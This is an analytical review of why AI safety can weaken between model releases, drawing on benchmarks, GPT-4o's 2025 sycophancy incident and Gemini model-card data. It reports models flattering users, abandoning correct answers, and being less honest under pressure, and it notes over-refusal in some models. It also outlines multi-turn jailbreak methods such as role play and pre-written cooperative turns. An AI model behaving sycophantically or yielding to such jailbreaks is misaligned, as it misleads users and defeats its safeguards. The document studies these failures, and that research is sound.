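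Tests of coding agents gave more favourable results. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.8-27B on 812 combinations of task and agent software. The newer model avoided every compromise on 310 combinations where the older one had failed at least once, and the reverse was true of only five. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 on 227 combinations and worse on seven. GPT-5.6 Sol also did somewhat better than GPT-5.5. On combinations where both had failed, the average share of failed runs fell from 93.6% to 89.0%.

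Across a wider range of models, newer releases are usually safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer models tended to commit fewer violations (a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violations). The trend was consistent for Claude and GPT, but weaker or uneven for Gemini and Qwen. This improvement could hide dilution, because a model's score might not change if its developer's safety methods improve while a new modality weakens their effect.

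Safety can also get worse during the training of a single model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open text model, from successive stages of post-training. The model's two main branches are Instruct, for ordinary answers, and Think, for extended reasoning. For harmful requests, the table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge considered unsafe.

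| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model much safer, and DPO then made both branches less safe. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench, but neither final version was as safe as Instruct had been after fine-tuning. On AILuminate, Instruct's rate of unsafe answers roughly doubled between fine-tuning and the final version, although this training used no images or audio. Attack success on Mitra's fixed requests also roughly doubled from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but ordinary text training can produce a change of that size.

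The later OLMo stages could have weakened safety because they included too little safety data, because they overwrote earlier safety training, or because their preference data rewarded compliance. Results from versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model suggest that the training objective matters a great deal. On SORRY-Bench, training on instruction-following reduced unsafe answers to 10.3%, training on code to 25.7%, and training on maths to 35.1%, while training on general data raised them to 55.7%. Latif and colleagues caution that these versions also differ in training data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the objective. Still, the rate of unsafe answers varied by 45 percentage points among versions of the same text model, so it is hard to attribute a smaller change in another model to vision.

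### Why outsiders can't separate the causes

A new release usually differs from its predecessor in several ways that could affect safety, and outsiders can observe only their combined effect. Mitra says that choosing between the explanations for Gemma 3 would require access to training details. Ford and colleagues warn that they can't attribute differences to particular training methods, because they could access the models only through the developers' online services.

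Those services can include filters that are separate from the model. Lee, Cho and colleagues distinguished refusals the model wrote from requests the surrounding system blocked. When the expected output was text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini 2.5's came from the system. A developer could therefore change a model's measured safety by adjusting a filter, without changing the model's weights.

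A model's settings can also affect its safety. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with the same weights and its "thinking" mode off, then on. The rate of unsafe answers was higher with thinking on at every size. It rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, though the difference in the largest could have been due to chance. If a new model thinks before answering by default and the old one didn't, a comparison between them partly measures the effect of that setting.

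Developers also test models before releasing them. If adding speech weakened a model's refusals, the developer could notice and add more safety training until the scores recovered. Outsiders would then see no loss, even though dilution had occurred. A released model may also refuse less often because its developer deliberately reduced refusals.

More comparisons of successive released models would help only a little. Safety fell in some pairs that gained a modality and in others that didn't, and there are too few clear cases of a new modality to compare the rates. Data on the share of training examples that concern safety would help more. OLMo 3 has an open training recipe, so researchers could count the safety examples at each stage and check whether unsafe answers rise where the safety share falls. For a model with vision, the developer would also need to release a text-only version of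 the same size that had been through the same safety training.

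## Conversational training and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them, OpenAI explained why the new version had behaved worse than the old one, which developers rarely do. The update changed the model's manner but added no new kind of input, so the cause can't be too little safety training on a new modality.

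### What OpenAI changed and what its checks missed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

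The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations) and better use of feedback, through an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

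The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Attack success rates measure the same kind of harm, so they could easily have missed the sycophancy too. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a release.

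### Dilution, conflict or both

OpenAI's statement seems to come closer to describing share dilution than any other developer statement. It says that the primary reward lost influence when the company added other things, which can happen when a developer sums reward signals. OpenAI doesn't say that it removed or changed the primary reward.

But the new reward also favoured agreement, at least some of the time, and that is conflict as well as dilution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that helps to separate the two. For a small amount of reinforcement learning, in simplified notation,

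$$\Delta\approx s\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,r)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in how often the model endorses a user's false belief and $s$ is the strength of the training. $A$ is 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that doesn't, and $r$ is the answer's reward. The covariance is positive if endorsements earn more than corrections on average, among the answers the model would have given before this training.

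If $r$ is a weighted sum of rewards, its covariance with $A$ is the weighted sum of their covariances with $A$. Suppose the primary reward has a covariance of −0.10 with agreement and carries all the weight. If the developer gives 30% of the weight to a reward uncorrelated with agreement, the total covariance becomes −0.07. Training still reduces sycophancy, but by less. If the 30% instead goes to a reward with a covariance of +0.30, the total is −0.07 + 0.09 = +0.02, and training increases sycophancy.

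OpenAI hasn't published how sycophantic GPT-4o was before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether that training increased sycophancy or only reduced it less than earlier training did. The formula is also only a first approximation. Under stronger training, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

How much user feedback rewards agreement seems to depend on who gives it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded how agreeable the paired answers were in three public datasets of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the better of two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time. This gap of 8.6 percentage points grew to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In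 Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries, the overall gap was only 1.5 points, and annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user had made an invalid claim of that kind. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to thumbs-up ratings, though its voters compare two answers and ChatGPT's users usually rate one.

OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile changes the model's input but not its weights, so neither dilution nor overwriting can explain that increase. Memory may have caused some of GPT-4o's sycophancy in the same way.

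OpenAI's explanation also assumes that there was already some sycophancy for the primary reward to restrain. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested for sycophancy in 13 saved versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pretraining to release. Every pretrained model shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". The habit of dropping a correct answer after the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained models but appeared in every post-trained version. A weaker restraint could bring back the shift towards a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, but the habit of dropping correct answers must come from something that post-training adds, which looks more like conflict.

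OpenAI published its account about a week after the release and called it an early assessment. The account included no reward weights and no ablations (comparisons with versions of the update that each left out one change). OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which sounds more like a badly chosen objective than a diluted one. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of training, so it isn't clear how much of the signal was new. OpenAI didn't report in either statement whether GPT-4o refused fewer harmful requests, so the case is evidence about sycophancy and not about refusals.

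### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested a similar change under controlled conditions in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, and fine-tuned five models on the results: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which required GPT-4o to keep every fact but also to validate users' feelings. Validating a feeling can come close to endorsing the belief behind it.

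The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, their error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. The abstract's higher range of 10 to 30 points seems to describe particular models and conditions. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points when the message also expressed an emotion.

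Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold, direct style. The change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm and cold versions were trained on the same prompts and mix of topics, so a change in the share of safety data can't explain why only the warm ones became less accurate. Reply length can't explain it either, because controlling for it reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Telling the models to be warm in a system prompt, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

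Warm and original models refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates. This is only mild evidence against the idea that conversational training weakens safety in general. About a sixth of the training conversations came from a category of refusals, which Ibrahim and colleagues included to avoid accidentally training the models to stop refusing. A developer who added only friendly chat might get a worse result. AdvBench's requests are also direct, and the vision experiments found much larger losses on jailbreaks than on direct requests.

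In a later study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth was to blame. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size and added a control that the Oxford study lacked, in which the replies kept their original tone. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on two of the Oxford study's tests and of safe answers on BeaverTails.

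| Model | Training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | None (original model) | 74% | 66% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Original tone | 65% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Warm tone | 65% | 60% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (original model) | 82% | 54% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original tone | 73% | 49% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | Warm tone | 76% | 45% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | None (original model) | 73% | 49% | 90% |
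| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Original tone | 70% | 35% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Warm tone | 71% | 44% | 86% |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since long chats with ChatGPT have little in common with short factual tests. This effect is closer to overwriting than to share dilution. The rate of safe answers rose or fell by no more than 6 points.

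Both studies may be right about the models they tested. The Oxford study's cold control used only its larger models, and its one 8-billion-parameter model was also the only one to lose general knowledge after warmth training. Small models may get worse after any fine-tuning of this kind, and larger ones mainly after warmth training. Shi and colleagues also didn't repeat the condition that mattered most in the Oxford study, a factual question from a user who states a wrong belief. They used a separate sycophancy test, on which the original Llama resisted the user's view only 3.7% of the time, leaving little room to measure an increase in sycophancy.

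Some of their own results suggest that training on warm replies can make a model less honest. In another experiment, they trained each model on 4,803 prompts chosen to resemble the tests, with replies that were either warm throughout or in a tone suited to the subject. On MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, the warm version did worse in all three cases. Llama scored 27% with warm replies and 42% with adapted ones, compared with 50% before training. Both versions used the same number of examples, so the difference must come from the replies themselves.

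Rewards for warmth can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rules suppressed those values. They had chosen values likely to mislead the judge, and randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. Adding a conversational objective therefore doesn't reliably cause sycophancy, whereas it would if any extra objective weakened the restraint on it.

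### Longer conversations with images

A conversational model also has to stay safe over many exchanges. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 17 models that take images. It paired 2,000 harmful requests with pictures and built each one into conversations of two, four, six and eight turns (exchanges between user and assistant). The table gives attack success rates for some of the models.

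| Model | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.0% | 42.2% | 49.0% | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.7% | 44.3% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.5% | 47.2% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |

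Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more than three times as often over eight turns as with a single prompt. The three Gemma 3 models had the sharpest rises in attack success from a single prompt to two turns, at 24 to 27 percentage points. Gemma 3 was also less safe than Gemma 2 on text prompts, but that is a separate problem from the gap between single prompts and conversations. All of these models blocked most harmful requests that came alone, so their safety training evidently worked for single prompts but covered conversations less well, as expected from thin coverage.

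The pattern doesn't show that a shortage of conversational safety examples caused the gap, partly because the conversations differ from the single prompts in more than length. Zhu and colleagues built jailbreak methods into the conversations, such as role play and earlier examples of harmful answers. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini wrote both sides of the conversations in advance, and the researchers edited out refusals, so each tested model continued a conversation in which the earlier replies attributed to it were all cooperative. The scoring may also have widened the gap. It counted answers about money, health or law as unsafe if they lacked a warning that they weren't professional advice, and a model might leave out such warnings in the middle of a chat.

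The choice of requests could exaggerate Gemma's rise in particular. For part of the set, Zhu and colleagues kept requests that three models, including Gemma 3 4B, had blocked, which would lower Gemma's single-prompt score. Selection can't fully explain the rise, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also one of the three and its rate rose by only 12 points at two turns.

Images may not be essential to the effect either. With pictures of random noise, four-turn attacks succeeded against Gemma 3 27B 37.4% of the time, compared with 20.3% for single prompts in the same test. A text-only version of these models might have had a similar weakness, but the study didn't include one.

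Zhu and colleagues suggest that models lose track of their safety rules as a conversation goes on, that several turns can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and that models copy the cooperative pattern of earlier replies. They didn't test these ideas, and none of them depends on how much safety training a model had. They also trained a separate model to infer the user's intent and remind the main model of the relevant rule. This made most of the models safer without changing their weights, although two Llama models became overcautious. The models could therefore still apply the rules once the separate model pointed out the danger.

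To test whether thin coverage is the cause, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same number of safety examples, one on single prompts only and the other on a mix of single prompts and multi-turn conversations. If the second copy behaved more safely in conversations but refused harmful single prompts a little less often, that would be good evidence that a fixed amount of safety training had been spread too thinly.

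## What developers disclose about dividing safety training

A developer's records would show whether safety's share of training fell when a model gained vision or speech. Some open developers publish enough for outsiders to work this out. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes model cards for its Gemini Flash models, which are short documents on how it built and tested each one. The cards compare each model's safety on text and on images with the previous model's, but don't show how much safety training either model had.

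### Safety examples in published recipes

Llama 2 and OLMo 3, discussed earlier, handle only text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data for an Nvidia guard model that checks both text and pictures. It lists six sources in rough order of size. The largest is labelled images with accompanying text, translated into 12 languages. The second is text-only safety data, and the third is harmless documents, charts and diagrams, which discourage the model from flagging ordinary paperwork. Nvidia has released most of this data, but licences and privacy rules prevent it from releasing the rest. All of the data is for training a safety classifier, so it can't show how a developer divides a chat model's training between safety and everything else.

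Safety data for images might be scarce partly because it is expensive to label. According to Singh and colleagues, labelling a safety example costs substantially more than labelling an ordinary language example, because it takes specialised judgement and often trained reviewers. Images that show real people or copyrighted work also face legal limits. A developer who adds vision may therefore be unable to expand its safety data as fast as its image data, which would reduce the proportion of safety data in training and leave few safety examples that involve images.

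Google gives much less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the post-training data as a vetted, multimodal collection of instructions and responses, plus human preferences and examples of tool use, but gives no quantities. Google lists data filtering, a form of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among its safety measures. A single figure for safety's share of training would therefore be hard to interpret even if Google published one, since safety could make up, for example, 10% of the fine-tuning examples and 1% of the reward weight.

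For the training data of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google refers readers to the model card for 3.7 Flash, which refers them to 3.6, then 3.5, then 3 Flash, and finally Gemini 3 Pro. None of the five Flash cards describes the data. The description in the Gemini 3 Pro card must be out of date, because Gemini 3.6 Flash has knowledge up to March 2026, while Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its releases, dates the latest version of the Pro card to November 2025. Google doesn't disclose in these cards how much of the training data added since then concerned safety.

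### Spending is not training share

A developer can spend more on safety training even as safety examples become a smaller share of the training data. Suppose a developer has 108,000 general examples and buys 12,000 text safety examples at $5 each, for $60,000. Safety examples make up 10% of the total. The developer then adds vision and doubles its safety budget, spending the extra $60,000 on 4,000 image safety examples at $15 each. If the general data have meanwhile tripled to 324,000 examples, safety examples make up 16,000 of 340,000, or 4.7%.

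A pledge to devote a fixed fraction of staff or computing power to safety research is even less informative about the share, because the research might concern future models, or ways to test and monitor current ones, and add no examples to the next model's training.

Much of the safety work on a released model also happens outside training. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapter on mitigations has five main parts: model training, safeguards that run during use, monitoring after launch, control of the AI system, and restricted access for trusted users. Only model training necessarily changes the model's weights, and that part is at most two pages long.

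A guard model is another way to make a product safer without changing the main model. Nvidia's guard model had an F1 score of 0.81 on two image-based tests, against 0.68 for the best alternative tested. (F1 combines the proportion of harmful inputs a classifier flags with the proportion of flagged inputs that are harmful.) Like the filters discussed earlier, a good guard model could prevent outsiders who test only the finished product from noticing dilution in the main model.

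### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's automated safety tests. The April 2025 preview broke Google's content policies 4.1 percentage points more often on text prompts and 9.6 points more often on prompts with images. For the general release version, the increases were larger, at 8.7 points for text and 12.9 points for images.

Dilution by a new modality can't be the cause, because Gemini 2.0 Flash already accepted images. Google had concentrated on making the new model follow instructions, and reports that it was more willing to engage with prompts that earlier models may have wrongly refused. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. This seems more like a conflict between objectives, or a deliberate cut in refusals, than safety data being outnumbered by other training data. But Google didn't publish a separate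 over-refusal rate for this model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the extra willingness was an improvement.

Google's staff also read the answers that the automated tests had flagged and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor violations, mostly sexual or hateful content that users had explicitly requested for creative work. False alarms could plausibly increase when a model refuses less, because a refusal contains little that the automated judge could misclassify. Evaluators outside the development team, using prompts that the developers hadn't seen, found safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google gives no numbers for this second test, so it is hard to weigh against the first.

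The larger increase on images could mean that safety training covered images thinly, or it could reflect only a higher starting rate. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had broken the policies on 5% of text prompts and 12% of image prompts, for example, the preview's rates would be 9.1% and 21.6%, an increase of about four fifths in each case. Without the actual starting rates, readers can't tell whether image safety weakened more in proportion.

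The excess of text violations more than doubled between the preview and the general release of the same model, although the general release added no new kind of input. When successive models differ by four or five points, that is therefore weak evidence that a new modality caused the difference.

### From Gemini 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash

Later Flash models mostly improved. The table combines the 2.5 Flash figures with those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and four successors from 2026: *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. It also includes figures for a smaller model, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*. All figures are changes in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements in every column except tone, which measures how the model handles sensitive topics.

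| Model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Images | Wrongful refusals | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash, preview | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 | – | +10.1 |
| 2.5 Flash, general release | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | – | +12.7 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 | +3.8 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | −14.41 | +14.59 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 | +8.9 |
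| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 | −3.31 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 | −0.47 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 | +0.2 |

The sign is easy to misread because an increase is better in some columns and worse in others. Google explained the sign in words for 2.5 Flash and, from 3.6 Flash onwards, labelled each row "lower is better" or "higher is better". For 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash, readers have to infer the direction from the colours and Google's summary that safety had improved. The figures for wrongful refusals are the most ambiguous. Google describes that test as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts", which would make a fall sound like a loss of ability, but the later labels show that a fall is an improvement.

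If the labels apply to the earlier models too, Gemini 3 Flash broke the policies less often on both text and images, and its rate of wrongly refusing borderline requests fell by 10.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also improved on all three measures. Both models must then have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just more or less cautious.

Models whose tone improved did not consistently become less safe. Tone improved by more than three points in 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, but text safety got worse only in 2.5 Flash. If any training on conversational manner weakened refusals by taking up a larger share of the total, we would expect text safety to have worsened in more of these models, unless Google also increased its safety training.

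Google built each model from 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash on the one before, so if each round of training had overwritten some of the earlier safety training, losses should have accumulated. Text safety improved three times and declined slightly once. But Google could have repaired any damage before release, so the series shows only that successive updates don't have to make a model less safe.

#### Why the image results barely move

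The zeros for images are suspicious. If two models each broke the policies on about 5% of 1,000 test prompts, and their results were independent, the chance of exactly the same number of violations would be about 4%. Four such matches in a row would be extremely unlikely. Most likely, the violation rate on this test was already close to zero, leaving no room for improvement. A test that easy might also miss a moderate loss of safety.

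Adding up the columns wouldn't give a reliable comparison of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 2.0 Flash, because Google keeps changing its tests and warns that results in different cards aren't directly comparable. The image figures suggest how much this matters. An excess of 12.9 points means that 2.5 Flash failed at least 12.9% of the image tests in June 2025. If 3 Flash failed almost none of the December 2025 tests, then 2.5 Flash, which was 2.3 points worse, failed only about 2% of them. Either the tests had changed a great deal or Google had updated 2.5 Flash in the meantime.

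If the Flash-Lite figures are also in percentage points, 2.5 Flash-Lite failed at least 21.7% of the image tests, because its successor improved on them by 21.7 points. Text safety improved by only 1.18 points in the same release. The larger gain on images could come from safety training aimed at images, as would be expected if earlier safety training had covered them thinly, but it could also come from better recognition of what the images show.

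#### Languages as another kind of input

Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 points worse on the multilingual safety test but slightly better on the main text safety test. Supporting more languages raises the same problem as adding modalities, because safety examples have to cover more kinds of input. If safety had weakened generally because it made up a smaller share of training, both results should have worsened, whereas having too few examples in some languages could weaken safety only in those languages. The multilingual result had improved by 5.45 points in 3.6 Flash, so 3.8 Flash may have lost that recent gain rather than developed a new weakness.

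The smaller changes may be noise. Google doesn't give the number of prompts for any of these tests, but if it used 1,000 for each model and the violation rate was near 5%, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly two points in either direction. That would be enough to explain the changes in text safety for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, but not the multilingual decline.

### Speech and video

The Flash models accept text, images, audio and video, but Google's tables have no separate safety results for audio or video. A model could answer harmful spoken requests more often than written ones, and the table above would not show it.

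Google DeepMind's model cards for two groups of audio models give no rates of harmful answers. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) covers a model for live spoken conversation, built on Gemini 3 Pro, and gives results for following instructions over a long conversation, reasoning about recordings and calling software functions by voice. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers translation and transcription models. Google reports that it ran safety evaluations and reviews on both groups before release, so the results presumably exist.

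Google relies on tests of other models for its most severe categories of risk. It argues that Flash Live is unlikely to reach the danger thresholds because it is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hadn't reached them. This argument is reasonable for capability, but it doesn't apply to refusals, because a less capable model can be more willing to answer a harmful request. The experiments with audio fine-tuning also showed that further training can make a model much less safe without making it more capable.

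According to Fortune, Google told reporters in 2025 that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". One critic worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model. The audio cards partly support this concern, since they refer readers to Gemini 3 Pro for the training data and most of the safety measures.

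Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Omni Flash* describes a model that creates and edits video with sound. The May 2026 version of the card has no safety figures. It lists production filters and digital watermarks as "post-training mitigations", although neither involves training the model. Google also restricted the model's ability to change what people say in a video while the company worked out how to offer this safely. Such a restriction can prevent harmful edits even if the model has had little safety training, so their absence wouldn't show that the model had learned to refuse them.

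### Gemini 4 Argon and the choice of baseline

Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is much longer than the Flash cards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 217 pages, plus a 14-page model card. He summarises the scores for safety, tone and refusals as improvements, but complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He says this is clearest in the sycophancy results.

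Dilution can go unnoticed if a developer changes which older model it compares a new one with. Suppose one older model gives sycophantic answers 10% of the time and another 20%. A new model at 15% is worse than the first and better than the second. If the developer publishes only the second comparison, outsiders will see an improvement. A table comparing the new model with the same older models on every measure would prevent this.

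### What outsiders would need

The most useful disclosure would be the results of repeating the single-mixture experiment described earlier with different shares of safety training. A full-sized run might be too expensive, but a developer could train a smaller model on the same recipe, as long as the developer didn't assume that the effect would be the same size in the larger model.

The next best evidence would come from comparing saved versions of a model from before and after it gained a modality. Flash Live allows a simpler version of this comparison because it accepts both text and speech. Google could give Gemini 3 Pro and Flash Live the same harmful text requests, then give Flash Live recordings of those requests. If Flash Live refused the text requests less often than Gemini 3 Pro, share dilution or overwriting would be likely causes. If it refused the text requests but answered the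 recordings, thin coverage or representation shift would be more likely. Google would have to run both models without outside filters and also test harmless requests, because a filter or a general increase in refusals could hide the difference.

To separate share dilution from overwriting, outsiders would also need the order of training and the safety share at each stage. A useful disclosure would include:

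- the number of distinct safety examples, how often the model saw each one, and their share of the training tokens
- how many of those examples use text, images, speech or a combination
- the weight on safety in reinforcement learning and any rescaling of the total reward

A developer could publish these as proportions without revealing the size of its training set, but proportions would not show whether objectives conflict. With GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, outsiders would have needed to know both the weight of the new feedback signal and how strongly it favoured agreement.
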